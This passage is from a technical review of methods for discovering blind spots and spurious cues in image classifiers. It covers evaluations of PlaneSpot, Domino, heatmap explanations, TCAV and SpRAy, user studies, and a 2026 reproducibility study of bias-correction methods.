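To score a method, let $S_m$ be a true blind spot and $\hat S_k$ a group that the method returns. The precision of the group is

$$BP(\hat S_k, S_m) = \frac{|\hat S_k \cap S_m|}{|\hat S_k|}$$

A group belongs to a blind spot if its precision is at least 0.8. The recall of a blind spot is the share of its images that all the groups belonging to it cover between them:

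$$BR(S_m) = \frac{\Big|\Big(\bigcup_{k:\,BP(\hat S_k,S_m)\ge 0.8} \hat S_k\Big) \cap S_m\Big|}{|S_m|}$$

The method has found the blind spot if recall is also at least 0.8. Pooling the groups avoids penalising a method that returns "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" when the blind spot is all zebras, since a user could combine the two. The discovery rate is the share of true blind spots the method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that don't belong to any blind spot.

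Suppose a model has one blind spot, containing 100 images, and a discovery method returns three groups of images. In group A, 45 of the 50 images come from the blind spot, and in group B, 38 of the 40 do. Their precisions, 0.90 and 0.95, are high enough for both groups to count as belonging to the blind spot. If A and B do not overlap, together they cover 83 of the blind spot's 100 images, which is enough to count as finding it. In group C, only 12 of the 60 images come from the blind spot, so that group is a false discovery.

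Group C counts as a false discovery only if it ranks above A or B, because Plumb and colleagues stop reading a method's list at the last planted bias it finds. They also leave out models for which a method found none. The published false discovery rates are therefore lower than the rates a user would see by reading the whole list.

### PlaneSpot and the conditions that make discovery fail

Plumb and colleagues also proposed PlaneSpot, a method based on the idea that clustering is easier in few dimensions. It takes the classifier's last activations before the class scores and compresses them to two numbers per image with scvis, a tool biologists use to tell cell types apart. It adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight, as a third number. It then fits a mixture model to the resulting points, using a statistical criterion to set the number of clusters. PlaneSpot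 ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, so a cluster with 20 errors among 40 images (0.5 × 20 = 10) ties with one that has 10 errors among 10 images (1 × 10 = 10).

The table compares it with Domino, Barlow and Spotlight. Its last column comes from a later test on photographs.

| Method | Discovery rate, drawn images | False discovery rate, drawn images | Discovery rate, photographs |
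|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Every method found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had more of them, and false discoveries rose. Many failures occurred because a method merged several blind spots into one group. Earlier evaluations had mostly used models with a single planted weakness, so they probably made the methods look better than they are. *ConceptScope* similarly objects that the usual error-based methods assume one strong bias per class.

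Every method except Spotlight had more trouble finding narrowly defined blind spots. All four did worse when the definition included whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. The type of feature mattered less for PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own activations, than for Domino and Barlow, which use another network's. This fits the concern that CLIP vectors can miss a pattern that affects the classifier's predictions.

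Settings also had a large effect. Two versions of Spotlight scored almost the same on average but differed in how well they found broad and narrow blind spots. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 extra models whose blind spots they knew, which a developer looking for an unknown bias cannot do. Some later evaluations choose settings without using known blind spots. Konforti and colleagues, for example, chose the number of slices for Domino by how well separated the clusters were.

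### From drawn squares to photographs

For the follow-up, Plumb and colleagues used 100,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. In one setup, the classifier had to detect animals, but the training labels were wrong for all zebras and for elephants pictured with people.

The classifiers learned all the blind spots that the researchers had planted in only 65 of 90 setups. The failures also followed a pattern. Among the blind spots that models learned, the share defined by two objects, such as elephants with people, fell from 54% when the researchers planted one blind spot to 40% when they planted three. A simple comparison would therefore have confused the effect of having more blind spots with the effect of having broader ones. When the researchers built new sets of models that varied one factor at a time, both effects held.

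The discovery rates on photographs were much lower, although the researchers relaxed both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino is uncertain, since each figure has a standard error of 0.05. Domino overtook Spotlight on photographs, partly because it uses CLIP vectors, which may suit photographs better than drawn shapes.

The false discovery rate could not be computed here because a model trained on photographs also has weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that found one would appear to be wrong. Even the planted blind spots are uncertain. If the model fails on zebras overall, the cause could be a total failure on some smaller group of zebras that nobody has labelled.

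### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted spurious cues instead of wrong labels, and tested whether common explanation methods would reveal them. They used hand X-rays for estimating bone maturity, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag or vertical stripes to every training image of one class, or blurred the background of those images. They kept only models whose spurious score confirmed that they depended on the planted cue, and compared them with normal models that depended on none of the three cues.

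The tests covered three types of explanation. Four heatmap methods (input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) mark the pixels that influence the model's prediction. TCAV scores how much concepts supplied by the user influence the prediction. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a test image.

Three measures cover different situations:

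- The known-signal measure takes a biased model and an image that contains the cue, and compares the explanation with an ideal one that points only to the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares explanations from a biased and a normal model on images *without* the cue. A high value is bad, because a user who looked at such images would see nothing unusual about the biased model.
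- The false-alarm measure compares explanations from the two models on images *with* the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model's explanation would then suggest a dependence that does not exist.

The researchers compared heatmaps using a standard index of how alike two pictures look. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. In a variant of the false-alarm measure, they compared the normal model's heatmap directly with the ideal one. The table gives the similarity between heatmaps of tagged images and a map of the tag alone.

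| Heatmap method | Hands, biased model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, biased model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as clearly for models that did not use it as for models that relied on it. Input-gradient heatmaps matched the tag slightly better for the models that did not use it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it.

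Guided Backprop has the best scores for biased models, but its heatmaps for biased and normal models were similar on untagged hand X-rays, with a similarity score of 0.75. Earlier studies had found that methods of its kind hardly respond to changes in a network's later layers, which would explain both results. The other three methods had similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' scale, so their heatmaps did differ between the two models. But two separately trained models would probably produce somewhat different heatmaps anyway, and nothing in a heatmap of an untagged hand indicates a tag.

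The blur defeated the heatmaps even when the researchers knew about it. Across the three tasks, the known-signal measure was between 0.13 and 0.35.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it did poorly on the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between biased and normal models. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did.

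Influence functions tended to rank training images with the cue highly when the test image also contained it, but the user had to choose such a test image and notice the pattern. A common quality measure for these rankings counts how many of the top training images share the test image's class. The cue appeared only in that class, so the measure rose when the model was biased, which made it misleading here.

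These methods fail when the user doesn't choose the right things to inspect. To find the tag with a heatmap, a user has to pick an image with a tag and ask for an explanation of the class associated with it. TCAV needs examples of tags, and influence functions need a tagged test image. Someone who already suspects the tag will provide these, but someone who doesn't could examine many images and find nothing wrong.

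Methods that extract concepts automatically should remove the need to guess. Adebayo and colleagues ran a small check of one such method, ACE, which cuts images into segments and then clusters them. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. ACE cannot extract a cue as a separate concept unless the segmentation isolates it.

### Two hundred people and a biased dog classifier

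The same study tested whether people could detect a biased model. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half the conditions warned participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
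|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores rated the biased model unfavorably. Without a warning, people who saw any explanation gave it a 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. The explanations seem to have made people a little more cautious, but Adebayo and colleagues do not count this as detection, since 3 is the middle of the scale. People shown influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so their ratings did not distinguish it from the biased one.

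*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, which reported more positive results for some explanations, also compares biased models with unbiased ones. A developer auditing a single classifier usually has no unbiased copy to compare it with. Even when two sets of explanations differ measurably, a person may not recognise the cause.

### Do slices lead people to correct conclusions?

In slice discovery, a program selects the images to inspect, but a person still has to work out what those images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this step with 15 computer-science students who had some background in machine learning.

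The model was a ResNet-18 with no planted faults that detected objects in MS-COCO photographs. For each of five objects (aeroplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli), the researchers took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and four sets of randomly chosen errors. The random sets were a baseline for what people could learn without an algorithm. Each student saw 12 of the 60 sets without knowing which method had produced them, and three students saw each set. For each one, the students looked at 20 images, described a group on which the model did badly, marked the images that fitted the description, and rated how hard the description was to write.

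Johnson and colleagues then tested the descriptions on other images. For each description, they ranked photographs of the object by CLIP similarity to it, checked them by hand, and kept up to 40 that fitted. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on 100 typical photographs of the object. They found at least 15 suitable photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

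| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Students also found slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, but only Domino's slices led to a statistically significant improvement in the correctness of their conclusions. About half the conclusions they drew from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong. The research team included PlaneSpot's developers, who had little reason to understate its performance.

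The two methods ranked in the opposite order on planted blind spots in MS-COCO. This may be because natural errors differ from those that wrong labels cause. The test may also favour Domino somewhat, because Domino forms its slices in CLIP space and CLIP also retrieved the photographs for checking.

The absolute percentages depend on the comparison photographs. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 typical photographs but in 58% of all broccoli photographs, probably because CLIP tends to pick clear, unobstructed views. Johnson and colleagues used the typical photographs for comparison because CLIP had also picked the photographs for each description. When they compared with the whole class instead, fewer descriptions counted as correct, but Domino still did best.

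Their most important result for other studies is that coherence, measured by the number of images that fitted a description, had almost no relation to whether the description was correct (a correlation of 0.06). Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, about the same as the overall rate for Domino and PlaneSpot. Plumb and colleagues had described how this can happen. Suppose a model recognises 90% of zebras pictured with people. An algorithm that looks for errors may return only the 10% that the model misses. All of these images show zebras with people, so the slice is perfectly coherent, and the user wrongly concludes that the model cannot recognise such zebras.

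People also disagreed about how to describe the slices. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one of broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. Even a correct description identifies a kind of image the model does badly on, not a cue it relies on. Broccoli on pizza, for example, may be hard to detect because the pieces are small or half covered in cheese.

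### Do words remove the guesswork?

Bias-to-Text and similar methods supply the description, so different users at least start from the same words. But users can still mistake a keyword such as "man" for the cue itself. *PRIME* (2023) also reports that text descriptions of clustered errors sometimes do not match the clusters, so it reverses the order, first tagging the images and then looking for small combinations of tags on which the model does badly.

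A user study could test whether people who read such descriptions reach correct conclusions. Eyuboglu and colleagues checked only whether Domino's descriptions included the name of the planted slice or a synonym, and planned to run user studies later. In the *VLSlice* (2023) study, 22 participants searched for groups of images to which a vision-language model responded consistently. Those who used the interactive tool collected more images in more coherent groups than those who worked from a sorted list. However, the study measured coherence, and Johnson and colleagues found that coherence does not indicate correctness.

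*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) describes a user study of AdaVision, a tool that lets a user explore topics described in words, suggests new topics and tests the model on matching images. Forty people with training in machine learning worked once with the full tool and once without its suggestions and automatic labelling. They found coherent failures in strong commercial and research models, under a strict definition of failure, and rated the full tool as easier to work with. Because they tested each idea as they worked, the study supports describing topics in words when users can test them immediately. It does not show that a finished list of keywords would lead users to correct conclusions, because no participant received one.

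A fair test would give keywords to one group of people and the misclassified images to another, then check both groups' conclusions on new photographs, as Johnson and colleagues did. To test for learned bias, and not only for kinds of images the model often gets wrong, it would also have to change the suspected cue and measure the model's response.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender reran five methods for correcting biased classifiers. Four of them need labels showing which training images contain the cue, so the researchers ran these twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, the only discovery method in the study.

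SpRAy computes a heatmap $h_i$ for each image and connects similar heatmaps in a network. One way to set the strength of a connection is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly the strength falls as two heatmaps differ more. From this network it derives a few coordinates for each image, such that strongly connected images lie close together, and then looks for clusters. If a classifier recognises some images by a watermark and others by a smile, the two sets should form separate clusters.

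The data were deliberately scarce. Four of the five datasets had 1,000 images each, in versions where the rarest combination of class and cue made up 1% of the images, leaving eight such images for training and two for validation. The cues were the brightness of the background behind a coloured square, the opacity of a watermark on CelebA portraits, gender in CelebA, and a hospital's colour cast in tissue images. The fifth dataset had 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, whose size correlates naturally with their stage of growth. The first four datasets each had two versions, making nine settings in total.

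SpRAy gave usable labels in five of the nine cases. It was nearly perfect for the squares and failed completely for gender. In the version of the watermark data where it worked best, it assigned 30 images to a rare group that had 10 true members, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. The original SpRAy study also used a watermark as its main example, but that mark was either present or absent, whereas here every portrait had one and only its opacity varied.

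Even in the successful cases, standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then drew the clusters by hand on plots of the coordinates. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same results. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with explanations, but Delzer and Bender's method was supposed to search automatically.

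The table shows how the labels affected two of the correction methods. P-ClArC removes the direction that represents the cue from the classifier's activations, and RR-ClArC retrains the classifier to be less sensitive to that direction. The figures are percentage accuracies, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue.

| Setting | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels |
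|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Squares, one rare group | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Watermark, two rare groups | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Tissue, one rare group | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

The RR-ClArC paper had reported that the method usually beats P-ClArC. With true labels, this held in eight of the nine settings. With SpRAy's labels, it held in only two of five, and on the follicles RR-ClArC made the classifier worse. Part of the problem was choosing among many trained versions with so little validation data. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor version can score 100% by luck.

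Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data, improved the classifiers much less than earlier studies had reported. In the CelebA version with eight blond men in the training set, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.6% to 43.0%. Kim and colleagues had reached 90.0% with the same method on the full dataset, which has 1,387 blond men. Delzer and Bender also changed the procedures, so their results are not a strict failure to replicate. They applied Group DRO to classifiers that were already biased, and they ran deep feature reweighting on training images instead of the separate set that its developers recommend.

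The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine settings. It edits images until the classifier's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the object has not changed, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The method needs no labels for the cue, but the teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. This gave the method information the others lacked. Bender also helped develop the method, so this part of the study is not an independent check.

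Kim and colleagues had already labelled groups successfully with keywords and CLIP, but Delzer and Bender write that they know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy except labelling by hand. Their study did not test Kim and colleagues' method, Domino or any other method that relies on captions or CLIP, so it does not show how well these methods would work with eight exceptions in 800 training images.
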